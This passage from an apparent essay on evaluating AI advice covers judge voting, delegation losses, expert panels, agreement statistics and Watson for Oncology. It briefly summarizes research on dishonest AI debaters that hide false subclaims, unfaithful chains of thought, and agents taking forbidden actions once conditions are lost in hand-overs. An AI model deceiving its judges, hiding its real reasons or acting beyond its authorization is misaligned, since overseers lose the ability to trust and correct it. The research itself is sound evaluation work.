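| One bad step, which 40% of judges would pass | 15% | 29% |
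| One bad step, which 60% of judges would pass | 23% | 63% |

In the last row most judges miss the flaw, so voting makes the flaw more likely to get through. If half of all trees are sound and the rest have this kind of flaw, about 60% of the trees that pass are sound with one judge and 59% with five. Ought's judges often missed flaws in this way. For most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. The setting with the best results used almost the lowest estimate for each step, with a threshold of only 23%, so one very doubtful judge could fail a tree, and on a long tree one careless judge could too.

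Voting works very well under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A separate call to a language model worked out each move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and a single rival has the rest, the right one wins with probability

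$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

With $p=0.9$ and $k=3$, this is 99.9%, and the system made more than a million moves without an error. With $p=0.4$, it is 23%. The method needs the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one and the votes to be independent.

Votes from different language models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task much like judging a step: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. If $\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth

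$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two further sets of questions the best member beat the panel. When all nine agreed they were still wrong 9% of the time, although some of these "errors" may be items on which the 100 people were themselves divided. An evaluator with a budget for nine model judges would do better to find out which one is best at the task, and to spend the rest on people or on a different kind of check.

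### Without a text to settle the matter

Ought could count its errors because it could check each claim about a review against the review itself. An evaluator can similarly check the factual branches of the knee tree, for example by comparing a verdict on "serious complications are rare" with published studies. The priorities branch has no equivalent source, so a judge who has to decide whether the patient's dread of the recovery outweighs her pain will tend to rely on what he would mind himself. The evaluator should ask the patient that question, and ask the other judges only whether the worker reported her words correctly.

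Indirect evidence is likely to be common here too. The man with the job offer may never write that he is afraid of being lonely, but he may mention his friends in four separate messages. A judge who sees only one of those messages may miss the pattern, like someone who reads only one sentence of that film review.

The weakest-link rule suits arguments in which every step has to be right, but advice on a decision usually depends on the combined weight of several considerations. In the worked example, a ten-point mistake in the chance of pain relief would leave the advice to the first woman unchanged but could reverse the advice to the second, and the rule would fail both trees for it. A better method is to apply the rule only to steps where a mistake could reverse the advice, and to report mistakes in the other steps separately.

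Close decisions also cause trouble for more elaborate methods, such as AI debate, in which two systems argue about an answer before a human judge and often break the question into subclaims. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both know it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by having one system choose the subclaims while the other only gives each a probability. The first system must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and it loses if it can't do so reliably.

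Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest opponent without needing much more computation. But their method rejects some sound arguments, those whose conclusion would flip if the probabilities of the subclaims changed slightly. The argument against surgery for the second woman is close to this kind. Rejecting it may be sensible when training an AI, but she still has to decide whether to have the surgery.

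### When every part is true and the whole misleads

Even perfect judges of single steps would miss an error in how the steps fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, made misleading stories entirely out of true statements. They had a language model retell the events from summaries of books and television episodes in the wrong order, which changed what seemed to cause what. A program that checked each fact separately scored 0.50 at telling the true versions from the misleading ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.64 when it judged the whole text at once.

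A similar error could arise in the knee case. Suppose one worker reports that the patient gave up her exercises in March, and another reports that her pain got much worse this spring. If the pain got worse after she stopped, the exercises may have been helping, but if it got worse before, she may have stopped because they hurt. A judge could pass both reports without noticing that the advice depends on which happened first.

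Workers can also make different assumptions. One might give the share of patients in pain one year after surgery, while another gives the share in pain after five years without surgery. Comparing the two figures would be a mistake even if both were correct. To catch this, an evaluator can require each reply to state the patients, time period and definition of pain it refers to.

Accurate summaries can also leave out information needed to combine them. In one task in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), agents predicted whether things were compatible, but each knew only some of the specifications. Pooling their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a single model given the underlying specifications was right in all 60. Two of the three models tested had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from reducing the details to a number. Similarly,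 one worker may be right that there is a 90% chance of a normal recovery, and another may be right that the husband is probably manageable at home. The conflict is visible only to someone who knows that the recovery rules out lifting and that the husband needs lifting every day.

### Lost when a question is handed over

A worker can also give a correct answer to the wrong question. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked models to look up facts such as the publication years of several books. In some runs one model did all the searching, and in others it passed each item to a separate worker. For one new novel, *The Night We Met*, the delegating model asked its worker about a song of the same name, and the worker correctly answered 2015. A judge who saw only the sub-question and reply would have given full marks.

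Accuracy on facts too recent for the models to know averaged 0.75 for a model working alone, 0.66 when it had to delegate and 0.64 when it could choose whether to delegate. Accuracy differed little on older facts. The delegating models tended to add details from memory, which were usually right for familiar books and usually wrong for new ones. A person's circumstances are also new to the model, so a sub-question about "knee surgery" could easily turn into one about keyhole surgery, a much smaller operation than a knee replacement.

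Information about failures also often didn't reach the delegating model. When a website refused access, a model working alone could detect this and try elsewhere, and it still answered 73% of the affected items correctly. With delegation, the figure was 52% to 54%. Telling workers to report such failures helped only a little. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models built AI agents, and in at least 29 of 292 builds the coding worker didn't receive a necessary detail in time.

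Replies can become less forceful as they are passed back to the step that combines them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines conditions that had to hold before an agent could act, such as a security approval before it sent out a document. After several rounds of summarizing, 97% of the hand-over notes no longer presented the condition as binding, although many still mentioned it. A doctor's "no operation until the infection has cleared" might reach the combining step as "recent infection noted".

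A good final answer can hide this damage. When Sun and colleagues told the acting agent to check for authorization, forbidden actions fell from 85% to under 2%, but the notes were as defective as before. An evaluator should therefore compare each summary with what it summarizes, even when the final advice looks sensible.

Trees with many levels produce summaries of summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents work out the hidden rules of small text-based games. One agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, while in a separate chain, eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The chain did only as well after eight rounds as the single agent did after about four. When the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82%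 of the loss in the games where the loss was greatest. For a delegated decision, this suggests letting the agent that combines the replies read the originals from the lowest level. That weakens Ought's idea of a narrow view for every worker, but it gives the evaluator a second summary to compare with the first.

### Counting the same study twice

Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced on whether an exercise programme would help the patient, and then a worker finds a study that triples the odds that it would. The probability rises from 50% to 75%. If a second worker cites the same study and the combining step treats it as new evidence, the odds triple again to nine to one and the probability rises to 90%, even though neither worker's reply contains an error.

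People also make the mistake of treating reports that share a source as independent evidence, which psychologists and economists call correlation neglect. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), AI agents who had read the same material tended to accept a rumour that the material suggested but didn't establish. More than half still accepted it after a majority vote, and also when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows in a simulation that counting reports instead of their sources can ruin calibration, though its model of how reports depend on each other is an assumption.

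One remedy is to label each claim with its source and count each source once, but this can discard useful evidence, since two workers may take different and equally useful facts from one study. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) therefore compares the results of several remedies, including deleting duplicates and giving overlapping reports less weight, with the exact probability that the evidence supports. For the knee tree, a judge who sees the sources of all the replies together can at least find the duplicates, which a judge of single steps can't.

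### When each agent assumes that another has checked

Psychologists have found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a version of this effect among AI agents. They asked either a single agent or a team of agents (one manager and eight programmers) to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to meet both requirements.

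With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and those that noticed missed cases were less likely to try to fix them. Statistically, these differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap.

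That 84% may be too high because the model that checked the transcripts for these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on a second task, recommending news articles. The two goals conflicted, so a team that missed more cases also spent less, and "worse" here means further from the balance a single agent would strike.

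The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only with some models. In the knee tree, the equivalent would be an agent responsible for the advice as a whole. An evaluator can look for such an agent in the record and check whether it compared the branches or only approved them one by one.

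### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Anyone who scores a step assumes that it affected the answer. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts a chain of thought as faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. An unfaithful one can still be persuasive, so a judge may give it high marks.

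A common test puts a hint at the answer into the question and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its written reasoning. According to the survey of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length mentioned it less than 20% of the time in a 2025 experiment, though such models are more faithful than others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites the objection that reasoning that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false.

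Faithfulness also seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it, and that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. This is a worry for personal decisions because a model can recommend knee surgery without working anything out. Even faithful reasoning doesn't remove the need to check the advice, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between its measures of faithfulness and whether answers were correct.

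Delegation gives the evaluator a more direct test, because the workers' replies reach the combining step as text that the evaluator can change. If the evaluator replaces the 80% chance of relief with 40% and runs the combining step again, the advice to the first woman should turn against surgery. If it doesn't, the advice didn't depend on the figure in the way the written reasoning described. A change in the advice would show that the figure mattered, but the model may still have weighed it differently from the way it described.

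## Agreement with a panel of experts

Changing a worker's figure shows whether the advice depends on it, but a system can respond correctly to every figure it receives and still give bad advice. To judge the advice itself, an evaluator can use an expert panel, a group of qualified people whose separate or pooled judgments serve as the standard. A system scores well if its answers agree with theirs. Doctors have used panels for decades to settle questions that trials leave open, so the best-developed methods come from medicine.

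### How a panel reaches a verdict

The usual model is the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which RAND, a research institute, developed with clinicians at the University of California at Los Angeles. The organisers review the research and then write patient scenarios. In *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues create scenarios for chest pain caused by narrowed arteries by combining the severity of the pain, the arteries affected and the strength of the heart's pumping. Panellists rate two procedures from 1 to 9 for each combination. Surgeons have also used the method for knee operations, and their scenarios can include what the patient expects from treatment, according to *ESSKA consensus initiative*.

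A high rating means that the expected health benefits exceed the expected harms by enough to make the procedure worth doing, leaving cost aside. *Management of Infants with Brief Resolved Unexplained Events (BRUE)* describes how panellists first rate anonymously, then discuss the ratings openly, and may then rate again. Discussion can bring out a fact that most of them had missed, but it also lets a confident member sway the others. Ratings tend to be more alike after a discussion whether or not the panel has learned anything, so an evaluator should report how far panellists agreed before they met.

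The organisers measure consensus but don't require it. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* gives the rules for panels of different sizes. A panel of eight to ten members agrees if no more than two of them rate outside the third of the scale (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median. It disagrees if at least three members rate in the bottom third and at least three in the top third. The table applies these rules to invented ratings of knee replacement from a panel of nine.

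| Ratings | Median | Spread | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Two outside the top third | Appropriate |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Three outside the top third, none in the bottom third | Depends on the rule |
| 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Three in the bottom third, five in the top third | Uncertain |

The ratings in the middle row show neither agreement nor disagreement. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* counts a procedure with a median of 7 as appropriate unless the panel disagrees, so the middle row passes. The i-CONSENT panel classed anything without positive agreement as uncertain, so the same row would fail under its rule. An evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the ratings.

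A panel can rate both surgery and exercise as appropriate for the same patient. This suits a preference-sensitive decision, because the panel identifies the acceptable options and the patient chooses between them.

The choice of panellists also affects the result. The i-CONSENT panel, which assessed advice on informed consent, had 14 members, five of whom represented patients. *Strategies for optimising early detection and obstetric first response management*, which used a panel on heavy bleeding after caesarean births, left out the women who receive the treatment because the content was so technical. That might justify asking only surgeons to estimate complication rates after a knee replacement, but not to decide how many weeks of recovery the relief is worth. For the man with the job offer, it isn't clear who the experts are. A recruiter may know whether the salary is fair, and somebody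 who has moved away from their friends may know more about the rest of the decision.

### What counts as a match

The evaluator needs a rule for comparing the system's answer with those of several experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed studies in which language models graded medical text and experts checked the grades. In one study, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert also gets easier as the panel grows. If the experts answered independently, a system with a 40% chance of matching each expert would match at least one of three 78% of the time.

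Requiring a system to agree with every member of a panel can make it look worse than it is. For *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, three shoulder specialists and three trainee doctors chose treatments for 40 fictional patients who had dislocated a shoulder for the first time. ChatGPT agreed with all six physicians on only five patients (12.5%). But the physicians agreed with each other on only six patients, so ChatGPT matched them on five of the six where it could have. The specialists alone were unanimous on 13 patients, and ChatGPT matched them on eight. These numbers are too small to show that its advice was good, but most of the shortfall in agreement behind the paper's title comes from disagreement among the physicians.

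A fairer test is to treat the system as one more panellist and check whether it agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other.

### Agreement beyond luck

Two raters who approve nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither reads the replies. Chance-corrected agreement removes the part of their agreement that their overall rating habits would produce by luck. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa,

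$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck.

Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more raters. Borgohain and Mariathas used it to measure agreement among three language models that classified grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. Kappa was therefore 0.15 divided by 0.35, or 0.43, which statisticians conventionally call moderate. For comparison, Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses in which kappa for major depression was 0.28.

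Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one answer is very common. Suppose two doctors each reject five of 100 replies and approve the rest, but have only one rejection in common. They agree on 92 replies, and chance alone would produce 90.5 agreements on average, so kappa is 0.16. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.91 for the same ratings. An evaluator should therefore publish the raw counts with either measure, especially if most of the advice is acceptable.

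Ordinary kappa counts a near miss as a complete failure. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, used a five-point scale from −2 to +2 to record how new evidence changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. Their version is

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\text{average gap observed}}{\text{average gap expected by luck}},$$

where the gap is the number of steps on the scale between the physicians' answer and the model's. If the physicians answered +2, a model that answers +1 gets a quarter of the penalty for answering −2.

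For scores such as marks out of ten, researchers often report the intraclass correlation instead. It is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

Suppose one doctor scores five replies 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a stricter doctor scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The doctors rank the replies identically, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.56 because the second doctor scores every reply two points lower. Another version of the correlation leaves out the term for differences between raters and equals 1 here. That version is suitable for ranking several systems, but an evaluator who wants to know whether one system is good enough to release needs the version that includes the term.

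*MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports weighted kappa and an intraclass correlation for a model and clinicians who scored medical case reports. It also reports a simpler agreement rate, which counts two scores on a ten-point scale as agreeing if they differ by at most two points. This rate should be interpreted with care because raters who picked numbers from 1 to 10 at random would agree 44% of the time, and raters who used only 7, 8 and 9 would always agree.

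### Scores that keep the disagreement

All these measures treat a split panel as a defect, and some test designers delete the items that split the experts. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* reports keeping 412 items and dropping 176 on which fewer than 70% of the experts chose the same side of the scale. The remaining items have a clear answer key, but an evaluator who did the same with personal decisions would delete many of the preference-sensitive ones.

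Script concordance testing, which medical schools use to assess reasoning under uncertainty, preserves disagreement among the expert panel by giving partial credit for minority answers. Each item presents a case, a hypothesis or plan, and a new piece of information. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side. The examinee suspects a stroke, learns that she uses an oestrogen cream every day, and marks how this changes the likelihood of a stroke, from −2 (all but ruled out) to +2 (all but certain).

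*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends the format for ambiguous situations that other tests measure badly. The format works for treatments as well as diagnoses. In *Pain Management in Older Adults* (2026), 13 geriatric specialists judged whether new information made a treatment more or less justified, and their answers became the scoring key.

An item for the knee case might propose a replacement and add that the patient lifts her husband every day. Suppose that six of ten experts answer −1, three answer −2 and one answers 0. If $n_j$ experts chose answer $j$, the credit for that answer is

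$$\text{credit}(j)=\frac{n_j}{\max_k n_k}.$$

A system gets 1 for answering −1, 0.5 for −2, 0.17 for 0 and nothing for a positive answer. As Custers (2018) explains in *The script concordance test*, an examinee gets full marks only for choosing the panel's most popular answer.

Under this scoring, an expert drawn at random from the same population would average $0.6\times1+0.3\times0.5+0.1\times0.17$, or 0.77, on the knee item, while a system that always predicted the most popular answer would score 1. A system that beats the experts' average may therefore be better than they are at predicting the experts' most popular answer, without having better judgment.

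Language models have so far stayed below that level. In 2025, McCoy and colleagues tested models on 750 such questions from ten collections, which 1,070 medical students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 senior physicians had also answered. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports that GPT-4o scored highest of four models, at 63.6%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but scored below senior trainees and senior physicians. The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the later journal version, reports a top score of 67.8%, from OpenAI's o3. Models trained to reason at length chose the extreme answers too often, and models often failed to recognise when new information should change nothing.

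Mehandru and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2, on similar questions about 194 emergency patients. They used only three physicians, two who answered separately and a third who settled disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same score 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings of the possible diagnoses had a correlation of 0.77, while no unaided model's ranking had a correlation above 0.63 with the agreed answer. Versions that reasoned at length were no better at updating their beliefs. All these models are now well behind the best available, so the results are more useful for showing how the test works than for judging current systems.

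### The advantage of answering "no change"

An examinee who answers 0 to every item can score well, because some experts choose 0 on most items. Lineberry and colleagues first showed this by recalculating the results of an earlier test, on which answering 0 every time would have outscored most of the real examinees. But that test's panel had only eight members, and Lubarsky and colleagues cite evidence that reliable scores need about 15.

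Lubarsky and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on three tests with larger panels. On a cancer radiotherapy test, always answering 0 scored 52.2, while medical students averaged 51.6 and trainee doctors averaged 71.2. Random answers scored 35.8. On the other two tests, always answering 0 scored about 15 points below the average examinee. The researchers found no sign that any real examinee had used this strategy.

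They also found that removing most of the items on which 0 was the most popular answer partly fixed the problem, lowering the strategy's score to two standard deviations below the average. But those items test whether someone can recognise irrelevant information, which is where the language models did badly. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* mentions another proposal by Lineberry and colleagues, a three-point scale. On the radiotherapy test, that scale would have raised the score for random answers from 35.8 to 43.7.

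In personal advice, the equivalent of answering 0 is a reply that says surgery has advantages and disadvantages and that the patient should talk to her doctor. Such a reply will rarely contradict any panellist, and for the second woman, whose decision is close, it may be roughly right. An evaluator can test whether a system hedges regardless of the case by including patients for whom the panel is nearly unanimous. A noncommittal reply about those patients should get almost no credit.

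### What makes physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas also investigated why physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a test of AI health answers. Each case paired one reply with one written criterion, and the data contained 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians.

The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two physicians who gave out marks at that rate by luck would disagree on $2\times0.77\times0.23$, or 35.4%, of cases. Corrected agreement is therefore

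$$1-\frac{0.225}{0.354}\approx0.36,$$

which is much less impressive than the raw agreement of 77.5%. (The calculation treats every case as having two physicians, which is true of 94% of them.)

Missing information made disagreement more likely. A separate group of physicians had labelled whether some of the questions lacked context, were ambiguously worded, or had no firm answer in medicine. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, so the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high. They split on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, about the same as with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01). An evaluator should therefore give a panel everything the patient told the system, including her answers to follow-up questions. This won't remove most of the disagreement, because the labels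 explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

For medical uncertainty, the physicians were marking whether a reply met a criterion, so the result doesn't show that they agree about hard choices. Two physicians can agree that a reply describes an open question fairly even if they would treat the patient differently. In the shoulder study, the doctors had to choose the treatment themselves, and all six agreed for only 15% of the patients.

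Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the marks, in addition to the 2.4% that came from differences between physicians. They attribute the remaining 81.8% largely to noise in individual judgments of particular cases. But their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so this remainder also includes real differences between replies. If one reply warns about blood clots and another doesn't, both physicians may pass the first and fail the second, and that difference is included in the remainder.

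By a rough calculation, about a quarter of the supposed noise is actually differences between cases on which the physicians agreed. For marks of 0 or 1, the variance between two physicians judging the same case is half their disagreement rate, or 0.1125. The total variance is about $0.77\times0.23$, or 0.177, so disagreement makes up about 64% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% that comes from some physicians being stricter than others leaves 61%. The remainder treated as noise is 21 percentage points larger, and that excess comes from the differences between cases.

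Some of the 61% may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves rather than disagreeing with each other. The data can't separate the two, because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies they had once diagnosed as atypia, a borderline abnormality, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. An evaluator can measure this inconsistency by slipping a few repeated cases into each panellist's pile.

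### Replacing the second panel with models

Panels are expensive, at about $40 per case in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), a study at a public hospital in Johannesburg. Two senior specialists read each patient's record separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. After that they scored one randomly chosen model's answer from 1 to 5. The study needed more than 10,000 evaluations of AI diagnoses. Panels scored answers for 300 patients, and a jury of three language models did the rest.

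To see whether the jury was a reasonable substitute, Bassett and colleagues also had a second human panel score 30 of the same AI answers. The jury and the second panel both worked from the first panel's conclusions and the AI answer, without seeing the patient's records. The table shows how closely each agreed with the first panel's scores, measured by weighted kappa.

| What they scored | Model jury (300 cases) | Second human panel (30 cases) |
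|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury did at least as well in every row, but with only 30 cases for the human panel, gaps this small could easily be luck. Averaging three models' scores also evened out some of the random variation in the jury's score. In another study, a jury of models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47, and clinicians had 0.43 with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the higher figure reflects greater consistency rather than better judgment.

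The jury was about a point stricter than the human panels on the five-point scale. Bassett and colleagues corrected this with isotonic regression, fitted to the 300 cases that both had scored. It converts each jury score into a typical panel score, and a higher jury score never becomes a lower panel score. Other model judges are too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges approved more replies than the stricter clinician did. The human raters also differed, approving between 52% and 70% of the same 50 replies. A correction based on one task or panel may therefore be wrong for another.

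A corrected jury also inherits the panel's priorities. If the surgeons on a knee panel care more about pain relief than about recovery time, isotonic regression will shift the jury's scores toward that preference.

### Experts on everyday advice

Most evaluations by panels concern medicine, but *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a panel for everyday problems. Kumar and colleagues took 50 requests for advice from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, they collected the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were teachers, human resources staff, fitness coaches, counsellors and others who give advice in their work. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they may not technically be.

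Without being told the source, each rater scored the four replies to two requests on six statements, such as whether the advice was likely to be effective and whether it fitted the person. The raters then ranked the replies by overall effectiveness and by likely long-term benefit. Both models did better than the top-voted human comments, and the gap was wider for long-term benefit. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, which here means advice that aims to please rather than be objective.

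The raters had to guess the long-term benefit because nobody followed up with the people who had asked for advice. These guesses can be wrong, because even advice that people follow may bring no lasting benefit, as in the British trial of GPT-4o.

Presentation may explain part of the models' lead. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a language model find gaps in the human comments and make small revisions. The revised comments ranked best overall. The model may have added something useful, but it may also have made the same advice read better. An evaluator could separate these effects by having one editor rewrite all the replies in the same style before the panel sees them.

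People who receive advice may want something different. In a survey of 148 undergraduates by the same researchers, many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friendly companion or an ordinary chatbot than with a structured coach, although the models had done well at structured guidance.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known medical AI system that hospitals judged mainly by its agreement with experts. IBM developed it in the 2010s with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York whose doctors trained it on their own treatment choices. It sorted each patient's possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Hospitals measured its concordance, the share of patients for whom it agreed with the hospital's tumour board (a group of specialists who meet to plan each patient's treatment).

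The result that attracted the most attention came from Bengaluru, India. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) reported 93% concordance for 638 patients with breast cancer. They counted a case as concordant if the board's choice was in either of Watson's top two groups, even if Watson ranked a different treatment higher.

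Watson's concordance with the board's original decisions, some of them two years old, was 73%. Because treatments had changed in the meantime, the board then reconsidered the cases on which it had disagreed with Watson, without seeing Watson's answers. This was a sensible way to avoid penalising Watson for being more up to date. But reconsidering only the disagreements can't lower the concordance, and would have raised it even if the board sometimes changed its mind at random. For a fair comparison, the board would also have had to reconsider some of the cases on which it had agreed with Watson.

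Ross and Swetlitz reported for the news site STAT in 2017 that doctors at a Danish hospital had agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and had dropped the project. A low figure doesn't prove the advice was bad either, since hospitals in different countries follow different guidelines and can't all afford the same drugs. Watson was trained on the preferences of one wealthy American hospital, so concordance partly measured how closely another hospital shared them.

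In 2018 Ross and Swetlitz published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. In one example, Watson suggested giving a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this was a test case, not a real patient. According to the documents, these recommendations resulted from training Watson on a small number of invented cases. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business.

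A concordance of 93% leaves room for such errors. It counts a harmless difference between two similar drugs the same as a recommendation that could kill the patient. It also doesn't measure whether patients who received Watson's preferred treatment lived longer or better, or whether anybody asked them what they wanted.

### When the experts are wrong or have different priorities

Critics of expert panels object that agreement with experts is a poor standard if the experts share a mistake. For years, for example, surgeons treated osteoarthritis of the knee by rinsing out the joint or trimming damaged tissue through small cuts, and many patients said they felt better. Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues (2002), in *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, randomly assigned 180 patients to one of these operations or to a sham operation in which the surgeon only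 made the cuts. Over two years, the real operations relieved pain no better than the sham. A panel of surgeons in the 1990s might well have agreed that the operation was appropriate, and a system that correctly advised against it would then have lost marks.

Bassett and colleagues looked for such mistakes directly. They chose the 20 patients for whom the expert panel and the AI models disagreed most, and gave both diagnoses to their most senior specialists. They took the verdicts as evidence that the models' combined diagnosis was better than the panel's. Because these were the most extreme disagreements among 300 patients, the result can't establish that the models are better in general. It does show the value of rechecking disagreements with the panel before marking them as errors, as long as the evaluator also rechecks some cases where the panel and the models agree.

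The second half of the objection is more serious for personal decisions, because experts can have all the facts right and still substitute their own values for the patient's. The two women with bad knees have the same medical scenario. If it doesn't mention recovery time or the sick husband, the panel will give one rating for both women, based on how its members would weigh relief against recovery. Adding panellists would make the average rating more stable, but it would still reflect the panellists' priorities instead of each woman's.

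Before using a panel, an evaluator can test whether its ratings reflect each patient's priorities. The panellists rate surgery for both women, with each woman's priorities written into the scenario and other patients in between so that the comparison isn't obvious. If the ratings are the same, the panel is ignoring the priorities or considers them too weak to matter, and the evaluator can ask which. Including patient representatives makes a panel less likely to overlook recovery time altogether, but they have priorities of their own.

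Defenders of panels reply that experts can be useful without identifying the best option, because they can still rule out clearly bad ones. They can reject an operation that works no better than a sham, or advice that gets the woman's medicines wrong, without knowing how she feels about recovery. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the ones in between. Their evidence is stronger for the good replies. Physicians split on only 1.9% of cases in the group with the best marks, but on 38.5% in the lowest group, where fewer than half of the marks were passes. The lowest group is broad and probably includes many middling replies. The pattern also results partly from the method, which uses the same marks to measure both quality and disagreement.

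The reply holds for errors of fact and for options that are worse than an alternative in every respect a patient might care about. It is weaker when "clearly bad" depends on values. A panel of cancer specialists may consider it clearly wrong to refuse a treatment that adds six months of life, while a patient who would spend those months in hospital may disagree. The RAND/UCLA definition has the same problem, because someone has to decide how much harm a benefit is worth before calling a procedure inappropriate.

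An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking panellists whether any well-informed person in her position could reasonably choose the option, rather than what they would recommend. Panellists who answer no would also name the fact that rules the option out, so that another expert can check it. This test will catch dangerous advice, but it won't separate good systems from mediocre ones if nearly all their advice passes. Surgery would pass for both women, even though exercise is slightly better for the second by her own ratings.

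## Rubrics for the quality of the reasoning

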